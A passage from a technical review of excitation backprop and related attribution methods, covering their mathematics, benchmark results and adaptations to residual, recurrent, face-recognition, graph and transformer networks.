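The result depends on the reference. The zebra's location gets 6 with an all-zero reference, but 0 with the reference that lacks only the elephant, because nothing at that location has changed. Both values are correct, but they measure changes from different references.

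DeepLIFT was the only one of the modified backward methods that passed the tests of Sixt and colleagues, and they traced this to its rule for linear layers. DeepLIFT keeps positive relevance $r^+$ and negative relevance $r^-$ separate. With $W^+$ for the positive weights, $W^-$ for the negative ones and $m$ for a mask that selects inputs above their reference value, the positive part is

$$r^+_{\text{below}}=m\odot\Big((W^+)^{\!\top} r^+_{\text{above}}+(W^-)^{\!\top} r^-_{\text{above}}\Big)$$

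In the second term, negative relevance passes through a negative weight and becomes positive, as on the route from L through $h_3$. A similar rule for $r^-$ lets positive relevance become negative.

Sixt and colleagues then removed this exchange by allowing only positive weights in the rule for positive relevance and only negative weights in the rule for negative relevance. The modified method converged about as fast as the $z^+$ rule. This is good evidence that the exchange prevents convergence and that a separate negative signal alone isn't enough to prevent it.

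### An opponent for the random walk

*Playing the Network Backward* extends excitation backprop's random walk to a two-player game. The first player starts at the class output. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is continues only if the neuron is active. A coin toss then decides whether the next connection has a positive or a negative weight. Among the connections of that sign, the player picks an input with probability proportional to its contribution, as in excitation backprop. The same player moves again if the weight is positive, and the turn passes to the opponent if it is negative.

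The value of a location is the first player's weighted number of visits minus the opponent's. Each positive connection along a route multiplies the weight of a visit by $2\alpha$ and each negative one by $2\beta$, where the factor of 2 makes up for the coin toss. Write $\Gamma_j^+$ and $\Gamma_j^-$ for the two players' expected weighted visits to neuron $j$, and $f(x)$ for the score. The paper proves that, in a ReLU network with a positive score,

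$$R_j=f(x)\,\big(\Gamma_j^+-\Gamma_j^-\big)$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ under the $\alpha\beta$ rule. The proof also shows that the players' choices form an equilibrium, which means that neither player could do better by choosing differently. The payoffs include a bonus for spreading choices over several inputs. Without it, players would always take the largest contribution.

For "zebra" with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the first player's visits to L have a total weight of 4, and the opponent never ends there. At R, the total weights are 1 for the first player and 3 for the opponent, so the values are 4 and −2, as before. The route from L through $h_3$ counts in favour of "zebra" because it crosses two negative weights, so the turn returns to the first player.

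With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, routes with negative weights contribute nothing. This leaves a one-player walk whose values, 0.75 and 0.25, are the marginal winning probabilities (MWPs).

The game also restores the influence of the score's sign and of the biases. If the score is negative, the first player stops immediately, so the class with a score of −4 gets an empty map. Each bias acts as an extra input where the walk can end, so its share of the credit stays there instead of passing to the image.

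A related theorem covers the gradient. If the weights alone determine the routes, and each visit counts in proportion to the size of the weights along its route, the first player's total minus the opponent's equals the derivative. For "zebra", the first player's total at R is 0.5 and the opponent's is 2, so the derivative is −1.5.

These theorems show that a game can describe each rule exactly, but not that the rule explains the network well. The paper acknowledges that the network's structure doesn't determine a unique game and that other games could give different insights.

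The framework includes a temperature $\tau$ that controls how strongly players favour large contributions. A player picks each input with probability proportional to its contribution raised to the power $1/\tau$. Contributions of 6, 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at $\tau=1$, which is the random draw of excitation backprop, and about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $\tau=0.5$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability of picking the largest input approaches 1, which amounts to a strict choice of one winner.

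### Routes can change while maps stay similar

The framework compares networks by the routes their walks take as well as by their maps. If $\Pi_A(\zeta)$ and $\Pi_B(\zeta)$ are the probabilities of route $\zeta$ in networks $A$ and $B$, the Hellinger distance between them is

$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_\zeta\sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

The distance between two networks is 0 if their route probabilities are identical and 1 if they share no routes. Suppose one network sends half of its walks to L and half to R through $h_1$, and another does the same through a different neuron. Their maps are identical, but the distance is 1 because they share no routes.

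*Playing the Network Backward* replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. The distance rose sharply with the first randomised layer and levelled off near the range for two unrelated random networks, 0.94 to 1. The maps changed less. On ViT-B/16, an image classifier built from transformer layers, the rule with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ gave a rank correlation of 0.454 between the maps before and after full randomisation, ignoring signs. This was the highest of all the methods tested, while the gradient's correlation was about zero. The same rule scored 0.299 on VGG-16 and 0.217 on ResNet-50.

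So the backward calculation can depend on the trained weights even when much of that dependence disappears from the final map. The paper says this doesn't fix the map, because a user sees only the map.

On VGG-16, the distance for the $\alpha\beta$ game was already 1 between two photographs of the same class in the same trained network, so we learn little from a value of 1 after randomisation. The distance is more informative on ResNet-50, where it averaged 0.79 for two photographs of the same class and 0.97 for two random networks. It also doesn't depend on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, since they affect the weight of a visit but not the probability of a route, so it can't show what excitation backprop loses by setting $\beta$ to zero.

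### Do signed rules make better maps?

The paper also tested the maps on 565 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines. Its reference rule has $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $\tau=1$, and every tuned version keeps the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Excitation backprop, which has $\beta=0$, was not among the tested methods.

Each cell of the table gives three numbers. The first is the share of the map that falls inside the object's outline (higher is better). The second, for pixel flipping, is the average class score as the researchers erased the highest-ranked fifth of the pixels (lower is better). The third is the largest relative change in the map when they added noise to the image (lower is better).

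| Method | ViT-B/16 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.411 / 8.08 / 1.29 | 0.522 / 10.96 / 1.21 | 0.481 / 5.91 / 1.45 |
| DeepLIFT | – | 0.542 / 9.32 / 1.19 | 0.543 / 5.29 / 1.27 |
| LRP-ε | 0.592 / 6.88 / 0.49 | 0.613 / 8.61 / 1.17 | 0.603 / 5.14 / 1.25 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 / 6.64 / 0.30 | 0.601 / 10.07 / 0.52 | 0.711 / 4.53 / 0.63 |
| Reference rule | 0.509 / 6.97 / 0.17 | 0.619 / 9.49 / 0.55 | 0.693 / 4.71 / 0.71 |
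| Game tuned for localization | 0.711 / 7.48 / 0.73 | 0.685 / 9.64 / 1.35 | 0.719 / 4.70 / 0.80 |

LRP-ε divides relevance in proportion to signed contributions and adds a small amount to the denominator for stability. LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions but keeps the negative ones.

The reference rule beats the pixel gradient on all three measures in all three networks. Its lower sensitivity to noise supports normalising, although its maps contain negative values. DeepLIFT is nearly as sensitive to noise as the gradient on VGG-16, so preventing convergence is not enough to make a map stable.

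The tuned game puts a larger share of its map on the object than any other method in the table. Its lead is clear on ViT-B/16 and VGG-16 but narrow on ResNet-50. On ViT-B/16, most of the improvement comes from a lower temperature. Around the chosen settings, lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.3 raises the share on the object from 0.461 to 0.723. The tuned game also led on Pascal VOC photographs without retuning, with a share of 0.459 against 0.413 for the best competing method.

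On ViT-B/16 and VGG-16, however, moving toward a strict winner makes the tuned maps worse than the reference rule at finding the pixels that matter to the score, and the maps change much more under noise. Relevance rules that keep negative contributions do best at pixel flipping on all three networks. On ViT-B/16, the lowest value for a version tuned for localization was 6.43, from AttnLRP, a rule designed for transformers. A map that concentrates on the object can evidently leave out things the classifier uses.

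None of these scores tests whether the negative values are correct, because the evaluation first takes the absolute value of every map. In the small network, the signed map for "zebra" is $(4,\,-2)$. Its absolute value is $(4,\,2)$, which has 67 percent of its total on the zebra. Excitation backprop's map, $(0.75,\,0.25)$, has 75 percent there, so it would score higher even though it wrongly shows the elephant as support for "zebra".

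## Does the method carry over to residual, recurrent and transformer networks?

Zhang and colleagues designed excitation backprop for neurons that add up weighted, non-negative inputs. Later networks also add whole layers together, carry activations from one time step to the next, or multiply activations by one another, and many of them have negative activations. The rule must be changed to work on these networks, and some of the changes affect what the map means.

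### Residual networks

ResNet-50 has 16 units, each with two paths. One path runs the unit's input through a few convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalisation. The other path, the skip connection, usually carries the input past those layers unchanged. The unit adds the two results and applies a ReLU.

In a trained network, batch normalisation multiplies each feature map by a fixed factor and adds a fixed amount. Facebook's code passes the backward signal through it unchanged. This is harmless if the factor is positive, because scaling all of a neuron's contributions equally doesn't change their shares, and excitation backprop ignores added constants. But the factor can be negative. Suppose two inputs contribute 2 and −1 to a convolution, and the factor is −1. After normalisation the contributions are −2 and 1, so the second input raises the result, yet the code gives all the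 credit to the first. Multiplying the factor into the convolution's weights beforehand avoids the error. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes such merging as an existing remedy for relevance propagation in convolutional networks.

At the addition, the code splits the signal $p$ in proportion to the values $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the two paths:

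$$p_1=\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2}\,p,\qquad p_2=\frac{x_2}{x_1+x_2}\,p$$

If two paths with values of 3 and 1 are added, a signal of 0.4 is split between them in proportion, into 0.3 and 0.1. An ordinary gradient would send 0.4 down each path, so the total could double at every residual unit.

The convolutional path ends in batch normalisation without a ReLU, so its value can be negative. With values of 3 and −2, the shares become 1.2 and −0.8. They still add up to 0.4, but they are no longer probabilities, and they grow without limit as the sum of the two values approaches zero. The code guards against division by zero in convolutions, but not here.

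The negative share also goes to the wrong input. Suppose the −2 is the sum of two inputs' contributions, 1 and −3, in the last convolution. The excitation rule passes the share only along positive weights, so the input that contributed 1 receives the whole −0.8, even though it raised the unit's output from 0 to 1. Giving the skip connection the full 0.4 and the negative path nothing would be closer to the original winner-take-all idea.

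The good pointing scores on ResNet-50 are weak evidence about how much this matters. In the best-layer comparison by Rebuffi and colleagues, the best plain map came from the end of the last group of units, before the signal had crossed a skip connection. The best contrastive maps came from there or from one group lower.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its activations from each step into the next. Each time step can serve as another layer in the backward pass, so a neuron's children include neurons from the previous step as well as features of the current video frame. The tanh function in common recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) is the obstacle, because it produces negative activations.

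Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017), in *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, replaced tanh with ReLU in the network itself and found similar performance on their tasks. Their maps therefore explain a ReLU network, and anyone with an ordinary LSTM would have to train a new one with ReLU before using the method. An LSTM also multiplies its stored values by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes from the input. The paper's equations cover weighted sums and give no separate rule for these products.

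To explain an action label, they use a VGG16 that turns each frame into features and an LSTM that reads the features in order:

1. Put all the probability on the action at the last time step, and send it back through time to the features of every frame. For a word in a caption, start at the step where the network produced that word.
2. Divide the result by its total over all $S$ neurons and all $T$ frames, so that a single distribution covers the clip:

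$$P_N^t(a_i)=\frac{P^t(a_i)}{\sum_{t'=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{S}P^{t'}(a_k)}$$

3. Repeat both steps with the signs of the output weights reversed.
4. Subtract the second distribution from the first, and send each frame's difference down through VGG16 to a convolutional layer.

Suppose the class signal leaves 0.3 in one frame and 0.1 in another, while the dual signal leaves 0.1 in each. After step 2, the class signal becomes $(0.75,\,0.25)$ and the dual signal becomes $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The difference is $(0.25,\,-0.25)$, so only the first frame counts as showing the action.

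To find when an action happens, Bargal and colleagues start at the frame with the highest total and extend the interval in both directions until they reach a negative total. The differences add up to zero over the clip, so at least one frame must have a negative total unless every total is zero. The procedure will therefore leave out at least one frame even when the action fills the whole clip.

They first tested how well the maps locate actions in space, using the pointing game on about 3,000 videos with boxes around the people performing the actions. The scores are percentages of hits.

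| Method | Each frame separately | Through time |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation backprop | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| Gradient | 37.3 | 39.2 |

Carrying the signal through time helped every method, but adding contrast lowered excitation backprop's result by more than 18 points. Bargal and colleagues attribute the drop to the contrastive map picking out what distinguishes an action, such as the waves for surfing or the hoop for a basketball dunk, while the boxes contain only people. That is plausible, since a person appears in nearly every action class, but they give only these two examples and did not check whether hiding the waves lowers the surfing score.

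Contrast did help locate actions in time. In one test they inserted an action into footage of a different one, making 128-frame clips, and counted a detection as correct if its IoU with the true interval was at least 0.5. For 65-frame actions, with the length given in advance, average precision was 73.5 percent for the contrastive version, 56.3 for the plain version and 47.7 for thresholding the class probability at each step. When the length was unknown, the contrastive version scored 62.0 and thresholding scored 35.7. Both did poorly on 11-frame actions of unknown length, scoring 4.1 and 3.4 percent.

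The advantage disappeared on real, untrimmed videos. The contrastive peak fell within the action 65.1 percent of the time, against 65.8 percent for the frame with the highest class probability and 57.3 percent for a random frame. Combining the contrastive and probability peaks gave 77.4 percent. Bargal and colleagues don't explain how they combined them. If a hit by either peak counted, part of the gain came from having two guesses.

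The method reached 57.9 percent, close to the 61.1 percent of the best detector trained on the start and end times of actions. However, the required IoU was only 0.1, and the method was given the action to locate.

For captions, accuracy was measured only on still photographs from Flickr30k Entities. The maps picked out the right object 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent for always pointing at the centre. The gain over an earlier method, Caption-Guided Saliency, is mostly in speed, because that method scored 50.1 percent but had to run the language part of the network 64 times per image.

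### Faces and molecules

A face matcher usually turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares distances between embeddings. Excitation backprop therefore can't start from a class output for the person in question.

*Explainable Face Recognition* (Williford, May and Byrne, 2020) instead starts from a loss that compares three photographs: the probe $p$ to be explained, another $m$ of the same person, and one $n$ of someone else.

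$$L=\max\big(0,\;\lVert p-m\rVert^2-\lVert p-n\rVert^2+\alpha\big)$$

The loss is low when the probe is closer to $m$ than to $n$ by a margin $\alpha$. The "subtree" version computes the derivative of this loss at every neuron, picks the neurons with the largest positive derivatives, runs excitation backprop from each, and averages the maps with the derivatives as weights. The gradients are thus used to select the neurons, and excitation backprop only shows where those neurons get their input. The paper's description has a sign problem, because it says the selected neurons bring the probe closer to $m$, but a neuron with a positive derivative pushes it away.

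A second version, DISE, uses an excitation backprop map to decide where to mask the probe, then measures how much each small mask changes the loss. The final map comes from those measurements, so an error in the backward pass mainly wastes some of the masks.

Unlike the pointing game, this test involved a known difference that the network must have used. Williford and colleagues had a program repaint one part of a face, such as the nose, and kept only the cases in which the matcher then no longer matched the face to the same person. For ResNet-101, this left 543 of 3,648 triplets. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels in each map with the repainted ones and counted how often the matcher's output flipped. The table gives the percentage of cases that flipped when each map wrongly marked 5 percent of the unaltered pixels.

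| Method | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | LightCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation backprop | 62.6 | 49.9 | 30.7 |
| Contrastive | 45.4 | 52.0 | 52.6 |
| Truncated contrastive | 58.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| Subtree | 79.2 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| DISE | 81.6 | 76.1 | 58.7 |

Contrast helped a great deal on LightCNN but hurt on ResNet-101. Truncated contrast, which keeps contrastive values only where the plain map is also high, did better than ordinary contrast on all three networks. Its inventors had noticed that contrastive maps of faces were often noisy, as we would expect if rescaling magnifies a small remaining difference.

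The subtree version can't separate features that the network itself combines. Williford and colleagues found that its maps could not show the eyebrows independently of the eyes. With only 1 percent of mistaken pixels allowed, the subtree version flipped 6.5 percent of the eyebrow cases on ResNet-101, while DISE flipped 72.3 percent.

Graph convolutional networks need less adaptation. They combine the features of neighbouring nodes, such as bonded atoms, in weighted sums, so the excitation rule applies if they use ReLUs. For a molecule, the map gives each atom a value. *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared four explanation methods on molecules. Contrastive excitation backprop marked the fewest atoms, and its maps differed between classes more than those of any other method except Grad-CAM. But its fidelity was low, meaning the atoms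 it marked mattered relatively little to the prediction.

Those two results are connected because smaller explanations tend to have lower fidelity, as *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) points out. That paper, which credits the measures partly to Pope and colleagues (2019), therefore compares methods that mark similar fractions of the graph. The method is still used as a baseline for graphs. *Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (2025) includes it in tests on networks that classify social media threads, and multiplies fidelity by sparsity to balance the two.

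### What breaks in a transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Attention layers combine information from different tokens, and small fully connected networks process each token separately. Both have skip connections and layer normalisation.

Negative activations are common in transformers. Their usual activation function, GELU, is a smooth version of ReLU that lets small negative values through, and layer normalisation produces larger ones by subtracting the mean of a token's features. Suppose a neuron has inputs of 2, −1 and −1 with weights of 1, 1 and −3, so that the contributions are 2, −1 and 3. Excitation backprop keeps only the first two inputs, because their weights are positive, and gives them shares of 2 and −1.

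In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) keep only the inputs whose contributions are positive, whatever the sign of the weight. The shares are then 0.4, 0 and 0.6. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) uses the same filter. On non-negative activations, this filter is the same as the excitation backprop rule. It fixes the arithmetic, but the original interpretation no longer fits, because an activation of −1 that receives most of the credit isn't a confident detection of a feature.

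**Layer normalisation** also divides a token's features by their standard deviation. Doubling all the features therefore leaves the output almost unchanged. Multiplying the gradient by the activations measures the effect of just such a scaling, so it finds almost nothing to pass on. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that the surviving fraction of the relevance is

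$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, about a millionth is left.

In an attention layer, each token produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares queries with keys, turns the matches into weights $A$ with a softmax, and outputs weighted averages of the values, $O=AV$. Excitation backprop requires one factor in each product to be a fixed weight, but $A$ and $V$ both depend on the image. If both count as inputs, gradient times activation credits the product twice. For $2\times3=6$, it gives 6 to each factor, or 12 in total. The softmax also adds negative effects, since a better match for one token lowers the weights of all the others.

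Skip connections cause the same instability in transformers as in ResNet-50. Chefer and colleagues give the example of two paths with values $e^a$ and $1-e^a$, which always add up to 1 although their shares grow without bound as $a$ increases. They rescale the relevance on each path so that the two totals split the incoming relevance in proportion to their absolute sizes. If an incoming 0.4 had split into totals of 1.2 and −0.8, the rescaled totals would be 0.24 and 0.16. This keeps the numbers bounded but turns a negative total into a positive one. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) instead divides relevance according to an estimate of how much each path influences the output for the given image.

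### Fixing the attention weights, or explaining them too

The usual remedy is to treat the attention weights and normalisation factors as constants during the backward pass. Attention then works like average pooling with unequal weights, and relevance flows only to the values. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 1 and 2, the contributions are 0.9 and 0.2, or shares of about 0.82 and 0.18. Ali and colleagues implement this with a few code changes that mark those quantities as constants before an ordinary gradient-times-input calculation.

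The map shows which patches supplied the content, but not which ones directed attention there. A leash might lead the network to attend to the dog but contribute nothing through its own value vector, so it would get no credit even though covering it could change the prediction. *Playing the Network Backward* also fixes the attention weights, and states that its explanations are conditional on the attention pattern that occurred. Using the full gradient through the attention block instead reduced the share of its best ViT-B/16 map that fell on the object from 0.711 to 0.624.

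Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance through the queries and keys as well. Their method passes relevance unchanged through activation functions and layer normalisation, and divides it equally between the two factors of a product. For a softmax with inputs $x_i$, outputs $s_i$ and incoming relevances $R_i$, they derive

$$R_{x_i}=x_i\Big(R_i-s_i\sum_jR_j\Big)$$

A softmax with inputs of 1 and 0 gives outputs of about 0.73 and 0.27. AttnLRP turns incoming relevances of 0.6 and 0.4 into −0.13 and 0, and a hidden bias term absorbs the rest. So a signal that starts as a probability distribution doesn't remain one. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that software can also run AttnLRP as a modified gradient-times-input calculation.

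Which treatment is better depends on the test. Achtibat and colleagues removed parts of the input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two score curves. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the fixed-attention method 2.53. The fixed-attention method rose to 6.06 when they gave it a rule that AttnLRP already had, which favours positive contributions in the linear layers. On this network, favouring positive evidence mattered far more than following the queries and keys. The difference between the methods was larger on language models, for example 10.93 against 7.85 for predicting words in Wikipedia.

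You et al. removed one word at a time from film reviews and compared each word's relevance with the resulting change in the output of the language model BERT. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for fixed attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

They also found that AttnLRP's equal split depends on the order of multiplication. For $2\times3\times4=24$, multiplying the first two numbers first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while starting with the last two gives 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one of the numbers to zero would remove the full 24. In a small attention network without a softmax, where the order doesn't affect the output, the explanations for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79.

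No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply excitation backprop to a transformer. The positive-contribution rule of Chefer and colleagues comes closest, but their final map also multiplies relevance by signed gradients at each attention layer, and these gradients supply much of the map's dependence on the class. In the ViT-B/16 tests in *Playing the Network Backward*, 61.5 percent of that map's total fell on the object. The map was also less sensitive to image noise than the plain gradient, with an average relative change of 0.51 against 0.92. The paper's theorem for attention allows $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, which would give a direct counterpart of excitation backprop with fixed attention weights, but it reports no results for that setting.
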